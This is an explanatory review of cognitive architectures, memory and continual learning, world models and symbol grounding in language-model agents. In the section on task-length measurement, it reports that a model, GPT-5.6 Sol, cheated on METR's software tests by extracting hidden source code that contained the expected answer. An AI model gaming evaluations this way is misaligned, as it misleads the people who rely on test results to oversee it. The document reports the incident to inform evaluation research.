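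When Soar reaches an impasse, it identifies the type of failure, works on it in a protected space, returns the answer and saves a rule with only the conditions that made the answer valid. None of the systems in the review combined all these steps, but some had parts of the process. PALADIN classifies the errors that tools return and looks up ways to recover. Shepherd can split an agent's run into branches and reverse it. Reflexion uses past failures to change later behaviour. Many agent frameworks can save a checkpoint and return to it, but a checkpoint doesn't identify what went wrong or set up the problem of fixing it.

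One way to get the whole combination is to put the language model inside Soar. *CogRec* (2025), a recommendation system outside Fan and Lan's sample, runs on Soar and calls a language model only when it reaches an impasse. Chunking then turns the model's answer into a permanent rule, so the system can handle similar cases without another call. The danger is that a bad answer could also become permanent.

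Present agents also tend to lack a part that monitors the whole run. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, argue that the usual agent loop needs another layer to notice when the run is going wrong and change course, a job that Soar's impasses partly did. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, write that agents depend on goals from outside. This doesn't distinguish them much from the classical architectures, since the blocks program was also given its goal of building a tower.

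### Does the structure or the learning do the work?

Researchers in Newell's tradition attribute a mind's intelligence to its fixed structure, or architecture. The Soar project therefore aims to include all the primitive capabilities needed for the full range of human cognition. On this view, knowledge is also essential, but a system can use it well only if its memories, decision cycle and learning mechanisms work together. If that is right, a poor architecture should limit even a system that knows a great deal.

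The computer scientist Richard Sutton drew almost the opposite conclusion in his short 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first, but that general methods able to use more computation eventually did better. The chess computer that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

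The history of cognitive architectures partly supports his view. Sumers and colleagues say the architectures declined in AI because they worked only in areas that people could describe in logical terms and because they needed many rules in advance. Language models eased both problems by learning from huge amounts of text.

But Sutton's argument counts more clearly against the hand-written rules than against the cycle. When Soar reaches an impasse, it can search for an answer and learn from the result, and Sutton recommends both search and learning. Soar's weakness was probably in what it could learn. Chunking combines rules that the program already has, so it makes existing reasoning faster but can't extract knowledge from text. Soar can also learn from rewards and by storing facts and experiences, but none of these methods turns vast amounts of raw text into general competence, so extra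 computation did much more for neural networks.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for combining neural networks with symbols, replies that agent loops bring symbolic structure back. This is correct as a description of the software. A harness consists of explicit variables, conditions and commands, and Newell would have recognised the rule "if the output is a command, run it and add the result to the text". This is good evidence against the view that a network alone is enough, but much weaker evidence against Sutton, who objected to building in what people know about a problem. The basic loop in Codex, for instance, can run a command without containing any knowledge of how to find a bug. Sumers and colleagues similarly recommend using code sparingly, for general procedures such as tree search that make up for a model's limitations.

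The best way to measure what the loop contributes is to change it while keeping the model the same. The Voyager paper compared the full agent with versions without a skill library, and the full agent explored the game better and progressed further.

That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the network matters. But it does not show that Soar's particular cycle is right, because many architectures could include a skill library. Fan and Lan do not claim that the missing classical mechanisms would improve today's agents, and propose testing them against the closest existing systems. Some of the loop's contribution may also move into the model over time. In 2023, Sumers and colleagues suggested training models on the kinds of reasoning that agents use, such as self-evaluation and reflection.

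Present evidence suggests that a capable agent needs some structure around the network, but that structure can be much simpler than Soar and need not copy a human mind. It is also much easier to change than the network. Anyone who can run a model can write a new harness for it without retraining, so a safety test that uses one harness may underestimate what the same model could do with another.

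## Long-term memory and learning after training

A harness can save notes for a language model, but the model's weights don't change while it works. Hendrycks and colleagues call the lack of long-term storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck to AGI. How much this lack matters depends on what memory does for a mind and whether something outside the mind can serve the same purpose.

### Four kinds of memory

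Psychologists usually distinguish four kinds of memory. Working memory holds what a person is using at the moment, such as a phone number between reading it and dialling it. Episodic memory holds particular events, such as last night's dinner. Semantic memory holds facts separately from the occasion of learning them. Most people know that Paris is the capital of France but don't remember when they learned it. Procedural memory holds skills, such as riding a bicycle.

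Brain damage can impair some of these kinds of memory and spare others. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, from Henry Molaison, a man with severe epilepsy. Molaison kept his vocabulary and still scored above average on intelligence tests, but he formed hardly any lasting memories of later events. He could still learn some skills. Over several days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising.

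### Fast learning, slow learning and overwriting

In 1995 the psychologist James McClelland and two colleagues proposed that the brain needs two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus learns fast and can store an event after a single exposure. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and extracts what many experiences have in common. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, explains that the hippocampus keeps new memories apart by using groups of neurons that overlap relatively little. The hippocampus later replays recent patterns, especially during sleep, which strengthens them and helps transfer them to the cortex.

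A network that stores everything in the same weights tends to lose old knowledge when it learns something new. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they first described it in small networks in the late 1980s. For example, an imaginary network might have two weights, both set to 1. For input A, it adds the weights and correctly outputs 2. For input B, it outputs the first weight, 1, but the correct answer is 0. Training on B lowers the first weight to 0, which corrects the output for B but changes the output for A from 2 to 1.

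The network could have learned both answers, since weights of 0 and 2 would get A and B right. Training on B alone missed that solution because B contained no information about A. If the trainer alternates between A and B, the weights move from 0 and 1 to 0 and 1.5, then to 0 and 1.75, and so on towards 0 and 2. On McClelland's account, replay from the hippocampus does something similar for the cortex by mixing new memories with old ones.

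*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) cites more recent research finding that the brain distributes memory across circuits in several regions, rather than keeping one type of memory in each structure.

### ACT-R's equation for forgetting

John Anderson's ACT-R has a precise account of when people can recall a fact. Every fact in its long-term memory has a base-level activation, B, which depends on when the person used the fact before:

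B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d))

Each t is the time in seconds since one past use, and d is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. With that value, each use contributes one divided by the square root of its age. If someone used a fact 1, 4 and 25 seconds ago, the contributions are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. They add up to 1.7, and the natural logarithm of 1.7 is about 0.53.

Higher activation makes recall faster and more likely to succeed. If the person in the example doesn't use the fact for another 75 seconds, the sum falls from 1.7 to about 0.33 and B falls to about −1.12. With ACT-R's standard settings, recall should then take about five times as long.

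The equation therefore predicts that people will recall recent and often-used facts best, and that forgetting is fast at first and then slows down. The contribution of a single use halves between 1 and 4 seconds after that use, then takes until 16 seconds to halve again. Both patterns are well established in human memory. Anderson argued that they suit the world people live in, where a fact that was useful recently and often is likely to be useful again. The basic equation does not account for the well-known finding that people remember more when they spread out their practice, so later versions adjust the decay rate.

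Language models forget differently, because a fact in the weights is at risk only when further training changes those weights. It does not fade if it goes unused for a year.

### Where a language model keeps information

A language model's weights work roughly like human semantic and procedural memory, and its context window works roughly like working memory. Files and databases outside the model can act as episodic memory if the harness records what happened and later puts the relevant record back into the context window.

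According to Behrouz and colleagues, the parts of the network that process the context respond to every new piece of text, while the parts that store knowledge never change after training. They compare this with anterograde amnesia, the condition Molaison had. Unlike the model, Molaison could still learn a skill through practice.

GPT-5 scored 0 per cent for long-term storage in October 2025, a result that follows almost directly from this design. The tests by Hendrycks and colleagues include remembering a phone number, the plot of a 3,000-word story and an invented cipher after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The questions come in a new session, so the answers are no longer in the context window, and the rules forbid external tools. GPT-5 could therefore rely only on its weights, which had not changed. The score fairly describes the network on its own, but it is a poor guide to what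 the network could do with saved notes.

### Attempts to write new knowledge into the weights

Researchers have worked for decades to reduce forgetting. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* sorts their methods into three groups. Some replay old material during new training, some restrict changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, and some add new capacity for each new skill.

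Behrouz and colleagues, most of them at Google, tried to build different speeds of learning into the network. Their design, HOPE, extends Titans, an earlier Google system with a memory module that keeps updating while the model is in use. HOPE has several such modules. The fast ones adapt quickly and soon forget, while the slow ones hold more lasting knowledge and can partly restore what the fast ones lose. Behrouz and colleagues report promising results on several tests, including learning a new language. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told the company's news service that the results do not solve forgetting but suggest that updating at several speeds can reduce it.

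O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a small open model twenty invented facts, one after another, and then asked about the first nineteen. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. A model that had really learned this fact should be able to say how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid.

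The model answered only 1 per cent of the questions about earlier facts correctly when the training repeated each fact as a plain statement. It answered 46 per cent correctly when the training used 24 varied examples for each fact, such as rewordings, questions and consequences. The original model answered 91 per cent correctly when given the relevant fact in its prompt, although under more lenient grading.

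In a further experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten more, and varied the training for each part separately. These are the shares of questions about the first fact that it still answered correctly:

| | Ten later facts taught by repetition | Ten later facts taught by varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| First fact taught by repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact taught by varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

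Whether the model retained a fact depended almost entirely on how it learned later facts. Teaching a fact carefully did not protect it from crude training afterwards.

Some of the facts that the model seemed to have lost were also still in its weights. O'Neill and colleagues looked at facts that the model had been taught by repetition but now failed every question about. Learning such a fact had raised the probability the model gave to the sentence stating it, and typically 69 per cent of that increase remained. A safety tester who questions a model to check that it has lost a fact could therefore be misled.

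Rehearsal, which means mixing material from earlier tasks into the training, helps a model retain much more of what it has learned. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a model kept 19.3 per cent of what it had learned on its first task after five later updates, but 84.8 per cent with rehearsal. The updates still damaged the model's general abilities. Over a sequence of six tasks, its scores on three general tests fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 13.7 points.

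Rehearsal also requires the old material, which is often unavailable to someone who downloads a finished model. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to the numbers a model uses to score possible next words. When a model trained on English is then trained on Korean text, every step slightly lowers the scores of English words that don't appear, and the usual training procedure magnifies these reductions. A one-line change to the procedure removed between 39.4 and 67.9 per cent of the forgetting in seven of the eight set-ups tested, while the eighth was unstable.

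Making models larger may not be enough to solve the problem. *CLaaS* (2026), a paper on a system that learns from feedback after release, cites a 2025 finding that forgetting got worse as language models grew. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning (lasting learning from experience after the main training) would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. None of these published results comes close to that, although AI companies may have better unpublished methods.

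### Can notes do the same job?

The alternative is to leave the model's weights unchanged and improve its external notes. Akinrele and colleagues review several such systems, including MemGPT, which moves information between the context window and outside storage. They find that these systems substantially improve retention and long interactions, but the memory stays largely outside the model.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) measured how much such a memory helps. The language model Mistral Large attempted 97 tasks four times each, with its weights frozen. Without a memory, it succeeded in 6.4 per cent of attempts. A memory built from its own experience raised this to 10.3 per cent, and one built from instruction raised it to 17.0 per cent. But in all three conditions it succeeded on all four attempts at only about 3 per cent of the tasks, so the notes had not made it reliable. It did best,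 at 28.9 per cent, when it used notes built by another model, Anthropic's Sonnet. Knowledge in notes is much easier to transfer between models than knowledge in weights, because notes can be copied as a file.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sets out both sides of the dispute in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. New employees often need six months to become useful, which seems to show that a worker has to keep learning. But if a model could hold those six months in its context window and learn well from them, its weights might not need to change.

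Patel thinks that what a model learns has to go back into its weights. He argues that a store that grows with every user and every month becomes unmanageable, and that a complete record of events is a poor substitute for learning from them. People compress their experience, which helps them see what applies to new cases. He adds that some skills, such as winning elections or building a company, can't be practised thousands of times in a simulator, so a system would have to learn them from a small amount of real experience. Hendrycks and colleagues object to long context windows on similar grounds.

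People who think notes are enough can reply that memory should be judged by what it achieves. In a well-known 1998 argument of this kind, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he learns in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, and the notebook does for him what biological memory does for other people. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the notebook should count as part of his memory.

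This reply is convincing for facts. A note can preserve an address indefinitely, and in the experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, the model used facts far better when they were in its prompt than when they were in its weights. But the experimenters had put the relevant fact in the prompt. An agent with a hundred thousand notes has to find the relevant one itself, and may not realise that it needs one.

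Skills are harder to put in notes. A person can't learn to ride a bicycle from written instructions. Language models can make better use of notes about skills than people can, because they can follow a written procedure immediately or run a saved program, as the Minecraft agent Voyager did. Notes are least useful for lessons from experience that nobody can write down, such as an experienced doctor's sense that a patient is sicker than the test results suggest. Learning that kind of judgement probably does require changing the model's weights, or something that works much like it.

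Molaison's case supports both sides. He could not form new long-term memories or live independently, but he still reasoned well, so a mind that has already learned a great deal can be intelligent in the moment without forming new ones.

Safety is another reason to prefer notes, since people can read and delete them, while changes to billions of weights are hard to interpret. Goodhart points out that trust in present AI depends on static weights, since a model that worked yesterday should work today, and that a continuously learning model could come to behave differently for different users. Tests before release would then be less informative about the model people actually use.

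### What longer tasks show

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time, measured by the time a skilled person needs. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that for programming tasks this length was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours.

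Later figures are even less exact. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. In one instance of cheating, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer (METR, 2026).

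In November 2026 METR published an update with harder tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a press report that the best models now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The length of tasks that models can do grew from 30 seconds to many hours, mainly through better training before release and better use of the context window. The models did not learn permanently from each job, so this growth is evidence that a system without lasting memory can do more than short tasks.

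It is much weaker evidence that lasting memory is unnecessary. Task length is measured by how long a person takes, and a model may finish far sooner, so a week-long task need not involve a week of experience. Lee also notes that the tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. A capable stranger could do them from the instructions. In most jobs, much of what a person learns in the first six months concerns colleagues, customers and past mistakes, and METR's tasks leave most of that out.

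Another METR study compared agents with people on a project where experience builds up. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers had spent about two years finding ways to train a small language model faster. Six AI models then tried to improve on their record, each with a budget of up to $10,000. Only two made real progress, of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The volunteers had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and remembering those failures may have helped them. But the project's maintainer found many of the agents' ideas unoriginal, so poor memory may not have held them back. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the same model the same job for several months, once with notes and once with changing weights.

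## Internal models of the world and planning

A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen, including what its own actions would cause. An animal or machine that has one can reject a bad action without trying it. In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism carries a small-scale model of reality in its head, tries out possible actions on it and picks the one that works best.

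Edward Tolman had already found evidence of something similar in rats. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik let some rats wander through a maze for ten days with no food at the end, and the rats kept making many wrong turns. On the eleventh day the experimenters put food in the goal box. A day later these rats made about as few errors as rats that had found food there from the start, so they must have learned the layout before they had any reason to use it. This contradicted the view of many psychologists at the time that rats learned a maze only through reward, which strengthened each turn that led to food. In 1946 Tolman's group blocked a roundabout route that rats knew and opened 18 new paths. The most popular path, chosen by 36 per cent of the rats, ran almost straight towards the food. This evidence is weaker, because a lamp near the food may have guided them.

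### LeCun's modules

Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a cognitive architecture built around a world model. LeCun notes that teenagers can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while the self-driving systems of the time needed millions of simulated trials and were still less reliable. He argues that teenagers learn faster because they already know how objects move and can predict that taking a bend too fast will end badly.

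The design has these parts:

- Perception turns signals from sensors into an estimate of the current state of the world.
- The world model fills in what perception missed and predicts the states that would follow from a proposed series of actions.
- The intrinsic cost is a fixed function that gives each state a number for the agent's discomfort. A robot's discomfort might rise when its battery runs low.
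- The critic learns from past episodes to estimate how much discomfort is still to come.
- The actor proposes actions and sends the chosen ones to the motors.
- Short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states with their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other parts to the task at hand and divides a long task into subgoals.

LeCun would put drives such as curiosity into the intrinsic cost. He compares several modules to parts of the brain, but he calls these parallels speculative and did not design the system as a model of people. He admits the configurator is the most mysterious part, since he doesn't specify how it would find subgoals.

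### Planning as a search for the lowest cost

Planning in this design means finding the series of actions with the lowest predicted cost. If s₀ is the current state and a₀, a₁ and so on are the actions, the world model predicts each state from the one before:

s₁ = Pred(s₀, a₀), s₂ = Pred(s₁, a₁), …

The cost module then adds up the discomfort of the predicted states:

F = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T)

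The actor looks for the actions that make F as small as possible. Suppose a car is approaching an icy bend and can either keep its speed or brake at each of two steps. The costs below are invented:

| First action | Second action | Cost after step 1 | Cost after step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | Keep speed | 0 | 20 (leaves the road) | 20 |
| Keep speed | Brake | 0 | 12 (skids on the ice) | 12 |
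| Brake | Keep the lower speed | 2 | 1 (slow but safe) | 3 |
| Brake | Brake | 2 | 4 (almost stops) | 6 |

An agent that considers only the first step keeps its speed, because keeping speed has a cost of 0 and braking has a cost of 2. An agent that looks two steps ahead brakes and then holds the lower speed, for a total cost of 3. It carries out only the first action, then looks at the road again and makes a new plan, in case its prediction was wrong. Control engineers have long planned this way. LeCun's main change is that the system learns its world model and part of its cost function from experience.

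The critic can shorten the search. If it has learned that entering an icy bend at full speed usually leads to a further penalty of at least 12, the agent can compare 0 + 12 with 2 + 1 after simulating one step.

A real robot has too many possible movements to list in a table. LeCun therefore makes every module differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in any action would affect the total cost. It can then improve the whole plan a little at a time. This planning, which he calls Mode 2, is slow, and the agent can plan only one task at a time because it has only one world model. In Mode 1, the agent goes straight from perception to action. The agent can train Mode 1 to copy the plans that Mode 2 finds, much as chunking in Soar turns the result of a search into a rule.

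### Predicting a summary of the future

The hardest part to build is the world model. A system could learn one by watching videos and predicting the next frames, but most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable and useless for planning. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate the movements of other cars but not the position of each leaf on the trees. A system that has to predict every pixel correctly will spend much of its effort on the leaves. When several futures are possible, it may also predict a blurred mixture of them.

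LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, called an encoder, turns the video so far, x, into a list of numbers, sₓ, that summarises it. Another encoder does the same for the next part of the video, y. A predictor then estimates the second summary from the first, and training reduces the distance D between its estimate and the real one:

error = D(s_y, Pred(sₓ, z))

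Since the system never has to reproduce the video, its encoders can omit the leaves. The extra variable z represents whatever the past does not determine. If a car is approaching a fork in the road, z = 0 could mean it goes left and z = 1 could mean it goes right, so the system can make two clear predictions instead of a blurred one.

This kind of training can fail if both encoders output the same numbers whatever they receive, because the prediction is then always correct but useless. To prevent this collapse, the training also pushes each encoder to keep as much information about its input as it can. It limits the information in z too, because z could otherwise contain the answer.

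Language models avoid the problem of endless detail because they can give a probability to every fragment in a finite vocabulary, whereas nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. LeCun objects that learning from text gives a model only shallow common sense, because people know much about the physical world that they never write down.

### What the design has achieved

The best-known test of the approach so far is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025. It was trained on more than a million hours of internet video, and then on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings, from which it learned the effects of an arm's movements. Meta's researchers used it to control arms in two laboratories that were not in the recordings. At each step the system searched for movements whose predicted result was closest to a picture of the goal. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place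 in 80 per cent of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent.

This is good evidence that a learned world model can support planning on a small scale. But the researchers also gave the system pictures of the intermediate stages of these tasks. In LeCun's design, the configurator is supposed to find such subgoals, and he left that part unspecified.

Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study on 29 October 2026 in which a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. The claim is hard to assess because both researchers favour one side of the comparison. Even if it is correct, a better picture of the world need not bring wider abilities.

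LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI, which has raised $1.03 billion to build world models, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He therefore has both a financial and a scientific interest in the question. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026) reports that he told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that language models are "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence. He also doubted that they could endanger humanity, which is a separate claim.

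LeCun's record on language models is mixed. In 2022 he wrote that they were capable of only very limited reasoning and that it was essentially impossible to give one a new goal while it was running. That part of his case now looks wrong, since the agents of 2026 accept goals in plain words and complete programming tasks that take people many hours. He now grants that language models are becoming very good at writing code, and bases his case more on the physical world. In November 2026 a mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the help of the language model Claude. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*, reports that LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence. Driverless taxis do carry passengers in several cities, although they use specialised systems. Many generally intelligent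 people can't drive either, but most of them could learn in a few weeks, and LeCun thinks AI lacks that ability to learn.

### Do language models already have world models?

Whether an AI system has a world model depends partly on what the term means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of system. Some studies look only for a record of the current state, such as the position of the pieces on a board, which is different from an ability to predict what would happen next.

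The most famous of these is about the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on about 20 million games, written as lists of moves. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, but only about 0.01 per cent of the moves it predicted were illegal. Li's group then trained probes, which are small networks that recover a particular fact from a larger network's internal activity. The probes misidentified the contents of a square 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for the same method on an untrained model. When the researchers altered the internal activity to represent a different position, the model usually predicted moves that were legal in the new position. It had evidently learned to keep track of the board and used this record to choose its moves.

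Later studies found that a model can predict very well while representing the world poorly. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by their answers included streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent.

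In 2025 Vafa and three colleagues tested whether a model that predicts planetary orbits has discovered the law behind them. They trained a network on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formula they found was nonsense, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. Three large language models, given some of the forces and asked for the rest, did not follow Newton's law either.

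Vafa's group concluded that such models rely on collections of rules of thumb. Their test on Othello supported this conclusion. When they trained an Othello model on new tasks, it tended to treat two different positions as the same if they allowed the same legal moves. This is consistent with Li's result, since a model can keep a record of the board and still fail to use it for a new purpose.

The orbit study shows that accurate prediction does not prove an accurate world model, but it is weaker evidence about what general intelligence requires. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits correctly decades before Newton explained them, and nobody doubts that Kepler was generally intelligent. Large language models can also state Newton's law and calculate with it when asked, so they may have failed this test because they did not recognise the problem.

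*AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (Potapov, 2026) tested newer models on small mazes that they could explore only through text. The model is given the size of the maze and its starting position, and has to find a key, a treasure and the exit. After each move it receives a short message, such as that a wall is in the way. Some squares contain a river that carries the model in an unknown direction, or a pit that leads to another pit.

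In the hardest set, with 20 squares, a player that moved at random succeeded 3.2 per cent of the time, and the small model GPT-5 Mini succeeded 3 per cent of the time. The stronger models GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded about 30 and 40 per cent of the time, respectively. When they had to write notes to themselves before each move, they reached 60 and 70 per cent. Potapov concludes that the models do not build the map internally, even though the messages contain all the information they need to build it.

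The figures for the two stronger models come from only a few runs, and Potapov says that people do much better but gives no human scores for these mazes. Still, the gain from notes suggests that part of a language-model agent's world model can be in its text rather than its network. Upreti and colleagues allow for this by defining an agent's world model as a maintained record of the task, the tools and the environment, and they point out that developers can inspect a record kept outside the network. Some coding agents go further and write a small program that simulates the puzzle they are solving. Potapov thinks that this is not enough for general intelligence, but such a simulator does let an agent test an action before taking it, which is what Craik had in mind.

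### A proof that general agents need one

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) sets out to prove that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have an internal model of its world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent that can keep looking at its surroundings doesn't need an internal copy of them.

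The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can always see the current state and can get from any state to any other. In a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, P. A goal is an ordered list of up to n subgoals, such as reaching the workshop and then picking up a tool, or a choice between several such lists. The agent's chance of reaching any of these goals must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.5, for example, it has to succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent.

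Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can set the agent goals and observe its choices can work out every P, with an error of at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P and δ are both 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for an agent that can handle goals with 101 subgoals, and at most 0.01 for one that can handle goals with 10,001. So even an agent that fails half the time must have an accurate world model if its goals are long enough.

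In the proof, an agent has to choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a green light with an unknown probability. The experimenter asks the agent to press the button 100 times and get either at most 60 green lights or more than 60, and the agent's first action commits it to one goal. A competent agent will choose the goal it is more likely to reach. The experimenter repeats the test with other numbers in place of 60, and if the agent changes its choice at about 70, the probability must be about 0.7.

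Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the result of its next action does not need a world model. Even if it chooses perfectly, it may be impossible to infer anything about the probabilities from its choices. An agent needs a world model only when its goals take several steps.

They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each trained agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the method's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

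The theorem applies whatever the agent's design or training. It is therefore much stronger evidence that world models are necessary than any number of successful machines that have them, which could only show that world models help. The theorem assumes that an agent sees all of its surroundings, but real agents usually see only part of them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to such cases.

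But the theorem proves that the agent has a world model only in the sense that its choices contain information about how the world works. Richens and colleagues state that this does not show how the agent uses the information, or whether it plans at all. A table listing the right action for every state and every goal would satisfy the theorem, although it would work nothing like a human mind. So the proof supports LeCun's view that a general agent must learn how the world works, but not the further claim that it needs a separate module for this. Richens and colleagues do think the result favours designs with an explicit world model, because the agent has to learn one anyway.

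The model can also be inaccurate about rare events. If P is 0.001, the first agent in the example above could be wrong by about 0.006, six times the true value. A system could therefore be competent at long tasks and still badly misjudge the chance of an unusual accident.

### Does meaning need a body?

According to an older objection, a system without senses can't understand its own symbols, however well it predicts. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown symbols. He called this the symbol grounding problem. He argued that some basic words have to be connected to things through the senses, and that other words can build on these. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can read that a zebra is a horse with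 stripes, and then recognise the first zebra they see.

One reply is that text preserves more of the world's structure than the dictionary example suggests. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that models trained only on text arrange colour words in a pattern that partly matches how people see colours. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark recovered the approximate latitude and longitude of cities from a language model's internal activity. Harnad could answer that an unlabelled map can have exactly the right shape without showing which city is which.

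Another reply comes from the philosophy of language. Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1975 that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but that his word "elm" still meant elms, because other speakers could tell them apart. A language model that learned its words from the same community might inherit their meanings too. This is a plausible account of what the words refer to, but it does less to answer Harnad's question of how symbols could mean something to the system itself.

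Even if Harnad is right that symbols need a link to the world, the link need not be a human body. People born blind learn to talk sensibly about colours, although they have other senses to build on. LeCun wants machines to learn mostly by watching, which they could do with a camera and few or no limbs. Many recent language models accept images as well as text.

For a software agent, the relevant world may consist of files, programs and networks. An agent that deletes a file and then gets an error message because the file is missing has a direct connection between the word "delete" and its effect. This does not teach it what a horse or a wet road feels like, and it may well lack the physical common sense that LeCun cares about. But an agent that works only on computers does not need a body to act and observe the results, whether it is repairing a network or damaging it.

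## Symbols, composition and learning from few examples

Harnad used his dictionary example to criticize an old theory in AI that thinking consists of rearranging symbols. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon stated this theory in its strongest form in their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976. They wrote that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

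A physical symbol system is a machine that stores physical patterns, joins them into larger expressions, and can create, change, copy and delete those expressions. An expression can stand for something outside the machine or for a procedure the machine can carry out. In Soar's working memory, for example, "A, on, table" stands for the position of a block, and a rule can replace it with "A, on, B".

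Newell and Simon used "sufficient" to mean that a large enough symbol system could be generally intelligent if someone organised it correctly. They used "necessary" to mean that anything generally intelligent, including a person, would turn out to be a symbol system. They thought evidence could refute either claim.

Language models make the second claim harder to judge. The fact that they run on digital computers, which are symbol systems, hardly confirms the hypothesis, because the computer's symbols stand for weights and other numbers. Newell and Simon meant symbols for blocks, people and goals, which nobody programs into a language model. The network may have learned something equivalent, but we can't tell from its behaviour alone.

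### "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John"

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were the wrong kind of theory for the mind. Their argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity.
2. A theory of the mind has to explain why such abilities come together, and not merely allow for it.
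3. Structured symbols explain it. If the first thought consists of "John", "loves" and "Mary" in a certain order, a mind that has it already has everything it needs for the second.
4. A plain network has no such parts. It might have one unit that becomes active for "John loves Mary" and another for "Mary loves John", and an engineer could easily build a network with only the first unit.
5. So networks leave systematicity unexplained. If an engineer does build structured parts into a network, it has become a way of running a symbol system, and the symbols do the explaining.

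They made a similar argument from people's ability to understand an endless supply of new sentences. Both arguments concern compositionality, the ability to understand and produce new combinations from known parts and rules. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained learning through observable stimuli and rewards, left out the internal structure that makes human learning compositional. It also argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, inherited this omission.

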